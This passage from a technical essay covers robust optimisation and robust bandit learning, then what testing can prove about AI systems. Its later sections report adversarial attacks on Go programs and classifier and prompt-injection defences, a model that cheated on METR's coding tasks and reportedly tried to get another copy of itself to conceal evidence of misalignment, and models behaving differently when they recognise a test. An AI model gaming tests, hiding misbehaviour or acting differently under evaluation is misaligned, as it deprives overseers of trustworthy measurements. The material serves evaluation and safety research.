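The main alternative is *stochastic optimisation*, which assigns a probability distribution to the data and limits the probability of a violation. Ben-Tal and colleagues reply that this is less conservative only if the data are random, the planner can identify their distribution, and she accepts a probabilistic guarantee. They doubt that such a guarantee means much to a pension-fund customer, who can't rely on the law of large numbers because he retires only once. This last argument is weaker than the other two, because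 someone who flies only once still has good reason to prefer the airline with fewer crashes.

Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, show how much can depend on knowing the distribution. In their example, an investor uses 300 months of past returns to divide money among ten risky assets and cash, and wants a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. Solving the exact stochastic problem for eight target returns took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took less than ten minutes.

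When future returns followed the historical distribution exactly, the stochastic plans were best, but their probability of loss was at most two to three percentage points lower than that of the two better robust methods. The budget version was more conservative. The researchers then changed every past return at random by up to 2%. At every target, at least one robust method beat the stochastic plan, while the budget version's results hardly changed. These results come from a single random trial, though the researchers describe such results as typical.

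Ben-Tal and colleagues also see some conservatism as an advantage. Engineers who design a railway bridge routinely make its parts 30 to 50% thicker than the calculations require, to allow for errors in the model and rare conditions. A robust planner can do the same by enlarging the uncertainty set. With a single probability model, by contrast, she can make one danger more likely only by making something else less likely. A planner who knows something about the probabilities, but not enough to choose one distribution, can protect her plan against every distribution in a set.

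## Planning and learning with a set of possible distributions

Suppose the dispatcher believes that the valley road floods on between 5% and 20% of days and has no reason to prefer any figure in that range. She can treat the range as an uncertainty set and choose the plan with the best worst-case expected result across it.

### Ellsberg's urns

Kosoy introduces this rule with the Ellsberg paradox. Urn I contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has a named colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value both bets on urn II less than those on urn I.

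No single probability can explain this. If red has probability p in urn II, the two bets on that urn are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $100. The bets on urn I also add up to $100, so the urn II bets can't both be worth less.

A set of probabilities can explain it. If the probability of red lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case probability of winning is 0.4 for either colour, so each bet on urn II is worth $40. Tossing a coin to choose the colour wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. Randomising can therefore beat the best fixed choice when there is a set of distributions, though it never does with a single distribution.

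Let κ be the set of distributions the planner considers possible, and r(a, y) the reward of action a if the outcome is y. The rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, is to choose

$$\arg\max_a \min_{P \in \kappa} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(a,y)]$$

Researchers call κ a *credal set* if it is closed and convex. Requiring this doesn't lose generality, because mixing distributions already in the set can't lower the minimum.

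Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. Standard expected utility theory requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's payoff is certain. They also require that someone who is indifferent between two options find a coin toss between them at least as good as either, as with the colours of urn II. Together with the usual conditions of consistency and continuity, these axioms imply that a person chooses as if maximising the worst expected utility over some credal set.

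The theorem doesn't determine which set a planner should use. The choice matters because the rule depends only on the worst distribution in the set. If the set includes one distribution under which a flood is almost certain, the plan may depend entirely on that distribution, however little evidence supports it.

### A ball around the records

In *distributionally robust optimisation*, the planner builds the set from data. She starts with the frequencies in her records and includes every distribution within a chosen distance of them, called the *radius*. This set contains possible distributions, unlike the ferry's data uncertainty sets, which contained possible weights.

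Suppose that 60% of the days on record were dry, 30% were rainy and 10% brought a flood. The dispatcher must choose one road for the season:

| | Dry | Rain | Flood | Expected loss at the recorded frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Ridge road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The simplest distance is *total variation*, the amount of probability she must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of ρ, the worst distribution for the valley road moves probability ρ from dry days to floods, which raises the expected loss to 0.16 + ρ. The same change raises the ridge road's expected loss to only 0.21 + 0.1ρ, so the ridge road is the robust choice when ρ is above about 0.056.

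She can choose the radius with Hoeffding's inequality. If the true distribution is further than ρ from the recorded one, then some event, such as "rain or flood", has a recorded frequency that exceeds its true probability by more than ρ. With three outcomes, there are six events that are neither impossible nor certain. If the records cover n independent days, each event's frequency is too high by more than ρ with probability at most $e^{-2n\rho^2}$, so the ball excludes the true distribution with probability at most $6e^{-2n\rho^2}$. Setting this bound to 5% gives $\rho = \sqrt{\ln 120/(2n)}$.

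| Days of records | Radius | Worst expected loss, valley | Worst expected loss, ridge | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.225 | Ridge |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.209 | 0.215 | Valley |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.212 | Valley |

With probability at least 95%, the true expected loss of her chosen road is no higher than the figure in the table. This holds for all plans at once, so it doesn't matter that she chose the road after looking at the data. Her expected loss is also at most 2ρ above that of the best plan for the true distribution, because any two distributions in the ball are at most 2ρ apart.

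### Other distances

Total variation treats moving probability from dry to flood the same as moving it from rain to flood. *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. If dry, rain and flood are one step apart in that order, moving 0.1 from rain to flood gives a distance of 0.1, while moving it from dry to flood gives 0.2. A planner can also use a divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidate distribution from the recorded one, which depends on the ratios between their probabilities.

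The following radii all let the worst distribution for the valley road raise the flood probability to about 0.20:

| Distance | Radius | Worst distribution for the valley (dry, rain, flood) | Valley | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.05 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.263 | 0.221 |

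The distances differ more when the records contain no floods. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball of this kind then gives floods probability zero, whatever the radius, because the divergence is infinite for any candidate that allows an outcome that never occurred. The other two balls still allow floods. A planner who worries about events missing from her records should therefore avoid this divergence or add the missing events by hand.

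Wasserstein balls also suit continuous data, such as exact rainfall, where future values may never exactly match past ones. If a plan's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, its worst expected loss over the ball is at most the recorded average plus L times the radius. But a radius that guarantees coverage can be very large when each day has many measurements. In d dimensions, the distance from a new point to the nearest of n past points is typically of order $n^{-1/d}$. With ten measurements a day, halving this distance takes about 1,000 times as many records. Planners therefore often test several radii on held-back records and keep the one that performs best, which gives up the formal guarantee.

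### An adversary outside the ball

More records reduce the chance errors that the radius allows for, but they don't reduce an adversary's power to change the distribution afterwards. With 1,000 days of records, the dispatcher chooses the valley road and expects to lose at most 0.209 per convoy. If a saboteur then opens a sluice and floods the valley every day, the dispatcher loses every convoy, whereas she would have lost 0.3 per convoy on the ridge road.

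With total variation, if the new distribution lies a distance s beyond the edge of the ball, the expected loss exceeds the guaranteed figure by at most s. She can therefore account for the adversary by adding the maximum fraction of days on which he can interfere to the radius. If guards limit his interference to 10% of days, a radius of 0.049 + 0.1 = 0.149 covers both his interference and the chance errors, and the ridge road becomes the robust choice.

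The expected loss per day stays below the guaranteed figure whatever distributions the adversary chooses from the ball, even if they see the plan first and choose a different one every day.

### Robust bandits

A learner may not know the set in advance. In a *robust bandit*, which Kosoy first called an imprecise bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm, and one of them, h*, is true. Kosoy and Pathak describe each round as follows, using rewards instead of losses:

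1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary sees the arm and picks any distribution from its set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

The value of an arm is its lowest possible expected reward, and V* is the value of the best arm:

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

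The regret $R_T$ compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will choose. If each set contains only one distribution, $R_T$ is the pseudo-regret of an ordinary stochastic bandit.

Suppose arm A's mean reward may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 in each round and arm B's is 0.5. The guaranteed values are 0.4 and 0.5, so V* is 0.5. A learner that always plays B has zero regret relative to V*, even if A's mean reward is 0.9 in every round. In that case, its regret against the best arm in hindsight would be 400,000 over a million rounds.

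Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses may be true at once and that a regret bound applies to all of them. If the class also contains the hypothesis that A always gives an average reward of 0.9, and this is true, a learner with low regret on the whole class must get nearly 0.9 per round, so always playing B is no longer enough.

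### Why use the weaker benchmark?

There is little need for it with ten arms. The adversary can fix his reply to each arm before the learner's draw, and every arm's expected reward is at least its guaranteed value. The best fixed arm in hindsight therefore has an expected total reward of at least TV*, so Exp3's regret bound of about 6,800 over a million rounds also limits the regret against V*.

The benchmark is more useful when there are infinitely many arms. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the duration of its traffic lights each day. The expected number of trips from one neighbourhood is fixed, but residents choose between the beach and the cinema for reasons nobody can predict, including the lights. A stochastic bandit doesn't fit because the destinations change unpredictably. Standard methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms need the reward to vary regularly with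 the arm, but here drivers may suddenly change their habits when a light's duration passes some threshold. A robust bandit needs only the *set* of possible traffic patterns to follow a regular rule.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, extends the optimism of UCB1 to sets of possible distributions. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set. If the allowed mean outcomes satisfy linear equations, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

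The constant depends on a number S between 0 and 1, which measures the angle at which the allowed mean outcomes meet the edge of the outcome space. When the allowed outcomes barely touch the edge, a tiny error in the estimated equations can greatly change the worst outcome. Kosoy proves that some dependence on S is unavoidable. In one family of problems with arms on a sphere in D dimensions, if S is of order 1/T, the regret is at least of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{0.8}$ for D = 11.

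That family also shows why inequalities are harder to use than equations. As S approaches zero, each hypothesis becomes an inequality on the mean outcome, and no exponent below 1 works in every dimension. The statement that arm A yields at least 0.4 is also an inequality, which causes no trouble with two arms, but similar statements about a continuum of arms can make learning very slow.

Regret can be logarithmic if the hypotheses are well separated, for example if under every hypothesis the highest possible mean of each inferior arm is below the best arm's guaranteed mean by a fixed amount. Arms A and B don't meet this condition, because A may yield 0.9. Kosoy applies the result to repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, where the bound grows with the number of action pairs to the power 17/3. If each player has ten actions, that factor is about 2 × 10¹¹, so the bound is useless at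 ordinary horizons.

### Estimating with a betting market

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to actions that are whole policies, so it also covers a learner that moves between states during an episode. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles, but describing the behaviour of the people around it requires a set of possible distributions.

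Their learner forecasts each action's outcomes using an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true but the market's forecast contradicts it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecast kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the contradiction can't last long. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error against a true one stays below about 12.2 with probability 99%, over any number of rounds.

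A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's mean reward is at least 0.7, the actual mean is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. This forecast overestimates the mean by 0.1 in every round. Another bettor therefore bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, which limits the total overestimate to order $\sqrt{T}$.

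In each round, the learner chooses its action probabilities so that any hypothesis implying much more reward than the forecast also differs noticeably from the forecast. For each hypothesis, the learner therefore either earns nearly the reward that the hypothesis implies or collects evidence against it.

For linear robust bandits, this improves Kosoy's bound by a factor equal to the dimension of the hypothesis class. For episodes with H steps, S states (S here is a count, not the angle) and A actions, the regret after T episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$ but depended less on the number of states. With constants set to 1 and rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only after about $S^7A$ episodes, or 50 million for ten states and five actions. Appel and Kosoy don't show how to run their algorithm efficiently.

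### The growing ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026) give a polynomial-time learner for a problem in which the arms form a ball, the possible outcomes form another, and the reward is linear in both. The unknown hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the mean outcome, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to a fixed total".

This learner starts with a small ellipsoid of combinations of arm and mean outcome and adds to it when the adversary does something new, whereas IUCB starts with many hypotheses and rules some out.

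1. If no outcome in the ellipsoid is possible for some arm, the learner plays that arm.
2. Otherwise, it finds each arm's worst reward among the outcomes in the ellipsoid and plays the arm for which this is highest.
3. It plays the arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The idea also works on arms A and B. If A has always given a reward of 0.9, the learner assumes that it always will and plays A. While this holds, the learner receives more than V*. If the adversary lowers A's reward to 0.4, the learner treats that drop as possible from then on and moves to B, so the adversary can surprise it this way only once.

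The adversary could lower the reward in small steps. But each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by more than $\sqrt{2}$, and the volume has an upper limit because arms and outcomes are bounded, so the number of enlargements is only logarithmic in the block length.

With blocks of n rounds, a block that contains a surprise may add regret of order n. In the other blocks, the average reward is below V* by at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the size of the noise. The total regret is of order $n + T/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithms. Setting n to $T^{2/3}$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million rounds with constants set to 1.

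Fixed blocks waste time when the surprise is large enough to notice early. Kosoy and Pathak's improved version replaces the hard boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty that grows with an outcome's distance from the ellipsoid's centre, and ends each block when the accumulated penalty reaches a threshold. This reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes, with improving the bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$.

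The constants in the explicit regret bound are so large that the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret for about the first 44 billion rounds when arms and outcomes are two-dimensional, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the outcome, and the angle is the most favourable one. The result shows that efficient learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that this algorithm performs well over a practical number of rounds.

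### Small changes that make the problem hard

Step 2 chooses an arm by maximising, over arms, a minimum over outcomes. For balls, Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a single maximisation with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, which a 2016 method by Daniel Bienstock solves in polynomial time. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard.

One generalisation replaces the ball of arms with a cube. Kosoy and Pathak show that finding the best arm can then mean solving MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each corner of the cube represents one division, and they build a hypothesis under which a corner's guaranteed reward rises with the number of links between its two groups. For a network of 100 points, 200 inequalities describe the cube, but it has about 10³⁰ corners.

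This makes planning hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. A fast learner with low regret would give a fast way to plan, because the planner could simulate the learner against the worst adversary and pick at random one of the arms it played. So no polynomial-time learner can guarantee regret of order $T^{1-\alpha}$, for any fixed α > 0, with a factor polynomial in the size of the problem, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

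The problem is also NP-hard when the set of outcomes is a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes) instead of a ball. This excludes many natural applications, though it is a worst-case result and particular problems may still be easy.

### What each benchmark gives up

A hindsight guarantee needs no hypothesis about the adversary, but it may be impossible. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems with changing states in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against V* avoids this result, but sometimes only because V* is low. In the earlier example of 20 junctions with misleading signposts, suppose every hypothesis describes a junction only by its position and its signpost. No such hypothesis guarantees that a convoy arrives, so V* is zero and a dispatcher who loses every convoy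 has zero regret.

A guarantee against V* also depends on the hypothesis class. If A's mean reward is at least 0.4 under every hypothesis but the adversary can lower it to 0.1, the guarantee no longer applies. Analyses of smoothed adversaries require a similar assumption, but the set of allowed distributions is usually known and the benchmark is the best rule in hindsight.

Neither benchmark accounts for the dispatcher's influence on an opponent. Suppose her hypothesis about the rival who shares the weak bridge and copies her is only that the rival may keep to the load limit or overload on any day. Her worst loss is then 1 if she keeps to the limit and 0.75 if she overloads. Overloading every day therefore has zero regret against V*, and it also has zero regret in hindsight, although she would lose far less if she kept to the limit and the rival copied her. To do better, she needs a bound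 on policy regret or a hypothesis that describes how the rival responds.

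## What a test result proves about an AI system

Anyone who tests an AI system has to choose between the same two assumptions. Either the inputs it receives in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, or someone picks them to make the system fail.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs independently from the requests a system receives, and the system handles all of them correctly. If the system fails on a proportion p of requests, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can rule out a higher failure rate at 95% confidence. After n tests without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

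The true failure rate may be far below the limit. But if it is exactly 0.1%, a system that receives a million requests a day fails on about 1,000 of them, and someone who makes 1,000 random attempts has a 63% chance of finding a failure ($1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$).

An attacker who searches for failures usually needs fewer attempts to find one than random testing would. A failure rate of 0.1% may mean that the system fails once in 1,000 tries on every input, or that it always fails on one input in 1,000 and never on the others. A test that uses each input once can't distinguish the two cases. If every input fails at the same rate, an attacker can do no better than keep trying, but if certain inputs always fail, he can reuse one as soon as he finds it, and he may find it quickly if similar inputs tend to fail together.

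Some failures are too rare for any practical random sample to reveal. A system that fails on one input in a billion passes 3,000 random tests with probability 99.9997%, yet an attacker who knows such an input can make it fail every time.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour. They find that the largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast rare behaviours over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they test. The forecast depends on the later queries resembling the tested ones.

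### Superhuman Go programs

In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to a minimax strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether self-play had made KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, safe from attack. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network but not see its weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass.

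Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. They then added a rule that prevented the trick, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games even when KataGo made 4,096 search steps (*visits*) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original program at ten million visits per move.

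The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it doesn't win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server.

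Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. This use was good evidence of how KataGo performs against ordinary opponents, but it had not revealed what an opponent searching for weaknesses could do.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. One alternated nine rounds of training between attacker and defender, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each finished program:

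| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a new adversary | Defender's visits in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the second program won only 4% when that program used 4,096 visits, although another adversary won 42% against it at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, but none of their defences stopped an attacker who could adapt. Judging the programs by the low win rates of earlier adversaries would therefore have overstated their security.

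More recent work finds the same difference in other games. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the comparison used only one training run per program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied population of opponents made fighting-game programs harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple strategies.

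### Defences that passed their own tests

An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defences, but often tested them only against existing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for testing against an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it.

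By 2020 most researchers were including such attacks in their papers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already faced an adaptive attack by their own designers. Stronger attacks reduced the performance of all 13. Three of the results were:

| Type of defence | Measure | Original claim | Re-test |
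|---|---|---|---|
| Network with deliberately irregular responses | Accuracy under attack | 50% | 0.16% |
| Detector based on random noise | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Classifier built from separate detectors | Accuracy under attack | 55% | 37% |

Twelve of the 13 original teams replied and confirmed the results. If the 13 defences had been a random sample, the results would imply, at 95% confidence, that at least 79% of published defences were open to stronger attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so this figure is only a rough guide.

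A tester who runs several attacks can still overstate a classifier's robustness by reporting accuracy against each attack separately. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 30% of images and another fools it on a different 30%. The classifier's accuracy is 70% against each attack, but only 40% against someone who picks the better attack for each image. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends reporting the 40% figure.

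Recent re-tests suggest that the problem persists. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence yet satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. For language models, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 re-test of 12 published defences in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. According to *SoK* (2025), only about 58% of proposed defences against backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) account for an adaptive attacker.

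An adaptive attack may also be a poor one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three kinds of attack against eight defences for Google's Gemini 2.0. The adaptive version did worse than the non-adaptive one in eight of the 24 cases. A real attacker could use either version, so in those eight cases the adaptive result overstated the defence's strength.

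When an automated attack fails, a tester still can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attacker weak. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of textbook-style defences but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but their failed attacks would leave the same uncertainty.

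In *GPT-Red* (2026), a language model trained against an attacker that kept searching for new attacks became steadily more robust to attacks held back from training. This is better evidence of robustness than success against familiar attacks. The Go results suggest a harder test, in which a new attacker trains against the finished model.

### When scoring changes the result

The calculation for 3,000 tests assumes that the tester can recognise a failure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had difficulty doing this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

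GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
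| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest and far beyond the length of any task in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, so it was not a neutral choice. More tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle which scoring rule is right.

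METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

The cheating is evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal or a wish to deceive. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reported other incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. These are harder to explain as misunderstood instructions, though they don't show what the model would do in general. METR's own tests focused on capabilities, not alignment.

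METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded incidents therefore can't rule out hidden misbehaviour, just as a long quiet period can't rule out an adversary who imitates a random process such as flooding. METR says that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

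OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Systems that recognise a test

A tested system may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It cites an earlier benchmark in which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so guessing would score 0.5.

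How well a model can tell a test from real use depends on the test. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, models did little better than chance at distinguishing real coding sessions from standard tasks run in the institute's test software. But when asked, two Claude models could distinguish tests for research sabotage from real use. The tests most relevant to safety may therefore be among the easiest to recognise.

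Recognising a test matters only if it changes an AI system's behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied this in September 2025 using tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises their finding that explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they change the reasoning while keeping the task the same.

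Other studies find smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how often they complied with requests under the two conditions. It also cites a 2026 finding that a model's statements about being tested have limited effect on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it are only weakly related. A high detection score is therefore not enough to show that a model's test results are misleading.

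If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the error in the measured rate can be large. Suppose a model takes a covert action in 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. In real use, where it almost never mistakes a task for a test, the rate is nearly 2%, about seven times as high. Running more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.29%.

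*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing its behaviour. A difference doesn't prove that the model intends to mislead its testers. The model may have learned to be cautious when it sees certain cues, without planning what to do when they are absent. However, a model with such a plan could produce the same results. The difference matters for predicting failures in use whatever its cause, but intent matters more for predicting what the model will do in new situations.

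Evaluators have begun to limit their conclusions accordingly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model often mentioned being tested, which made the results unreliable.

### Ordinary use and attack

Many deployed systems rarely meet an attacker. A program that sorts a company's invoices will mostly receive ordinary invoices, so a random sample of them is the right evidence for its owner. Security researchers have sometimes failed to persuade people who run such systems that this evidence is not enough. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which organisations knew about adversarial examples but found the threat "futuristic".

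A random sample of test cases can show how an AI system behaves in practice only if it is drawn from real use. Questions drawn at random from a public benchmark don't meet this requirement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict behaviour in practice, and says that understanding the risk requires examining real deployments.

The answer also depends on what share of requests come from attackers. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 80% of attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.108%. Attacks cause half of all failures once they make up about one request in 800. Even below that level, they may cause most of the harm, because an attacker can choose the failures that do the most damage.

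A tester should report the failure rate on ordinary inputs and the success rate of an attacker separately, because a single average would hide the difference. The failure rate should come with the number of tests, the source of the inputs and the upper confidence limit. The attacker's success rate should be measured with an attacker who knew the finished system, using the best attack for each input. The tester should also state how much time, computing power and access the attacker had, since a success rate after two hours means something different from the same rate after two months. If the system may recognise tests, the tester should also give separate rates for tasks with and without signs of a test.

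Testing an AI system on enough ordinary inputs gives an upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use. Testing it against an attacker gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, because a better attacker may find more failures. An upper limit on what an attacker can achieve requires a proof that covers every input the attacker could choose.

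## Checking a formal safety guarantee for an AI system

The proof of Exp3's regret bound covers every possible table of losses. Anyone relying on such a proof still has to check what it assumes and whether the quantity it bounds matters for safety. The first four checks below establish whether the theorem applies and what it bounds, and the last three establish whether a system that meets the guarantee would be safe.

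| Check | Reason | Exp3 in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which environments does it cover? | Outside its assumptions, the guarantee has no force | Any losses from 0 to 1 |
| 2. What does it compare the system with? | A system can match a bad benchmark and still do harm | The best single arm in hindsight |
| 3. What may the adversary see and remember? | An adversary that sees the random draw or reacts to past choices can do far more damage | It must not see the current draw, and the bound doesn't limit policy regret |
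| 4. Does it hold on average or with high probability? | Lucky runs can offset disastrous ones in an average | On average |
| 5. How many failures does it tolerate? | A small rate can be a large total | About 6,800 more than the best arm |
| 6. Can the harm be undone? | Learning by trial requires another trial | The theory assumes that it can |
| 7. Is the measured loss the harm we care about? | The learner reduces only what someone records | Depends entirely on the records |

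### What Exp3's guarantee permits

Suppose the ten arms are ten rules by which an AI system could set drug doses for a million patients, and a loss of 1 is a fatal error. Exp3's bound on average regret is about 6,800, or 0.7% of the patients. That would be excellent for a system that places advertisements, but here it allows 6,800 more deaths than the best rule would cause. The best rule may itself be dangerous. If one patient in 1,000 would die under it, the guarantee allows about 7,800 deaths in total. If half the patients would die under it, a learner that causes 500,000 deaths has zero regret.

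A hospital that uses the system only once should also ask how badly a single run could go. Exp3-IX has a regret bound that holds with 99% probability, but that bound is about 29,200.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. On some tables of losses, every bandit learner has average regret of at least about 640 over a million rounds. Even on a very easy table, where one rule is harmless and the other nine are always fatal, an average of 4.5 patients die before the learner finds the harmless rule, because nothing indicates which one it is and the learner has to try the rules one by one.

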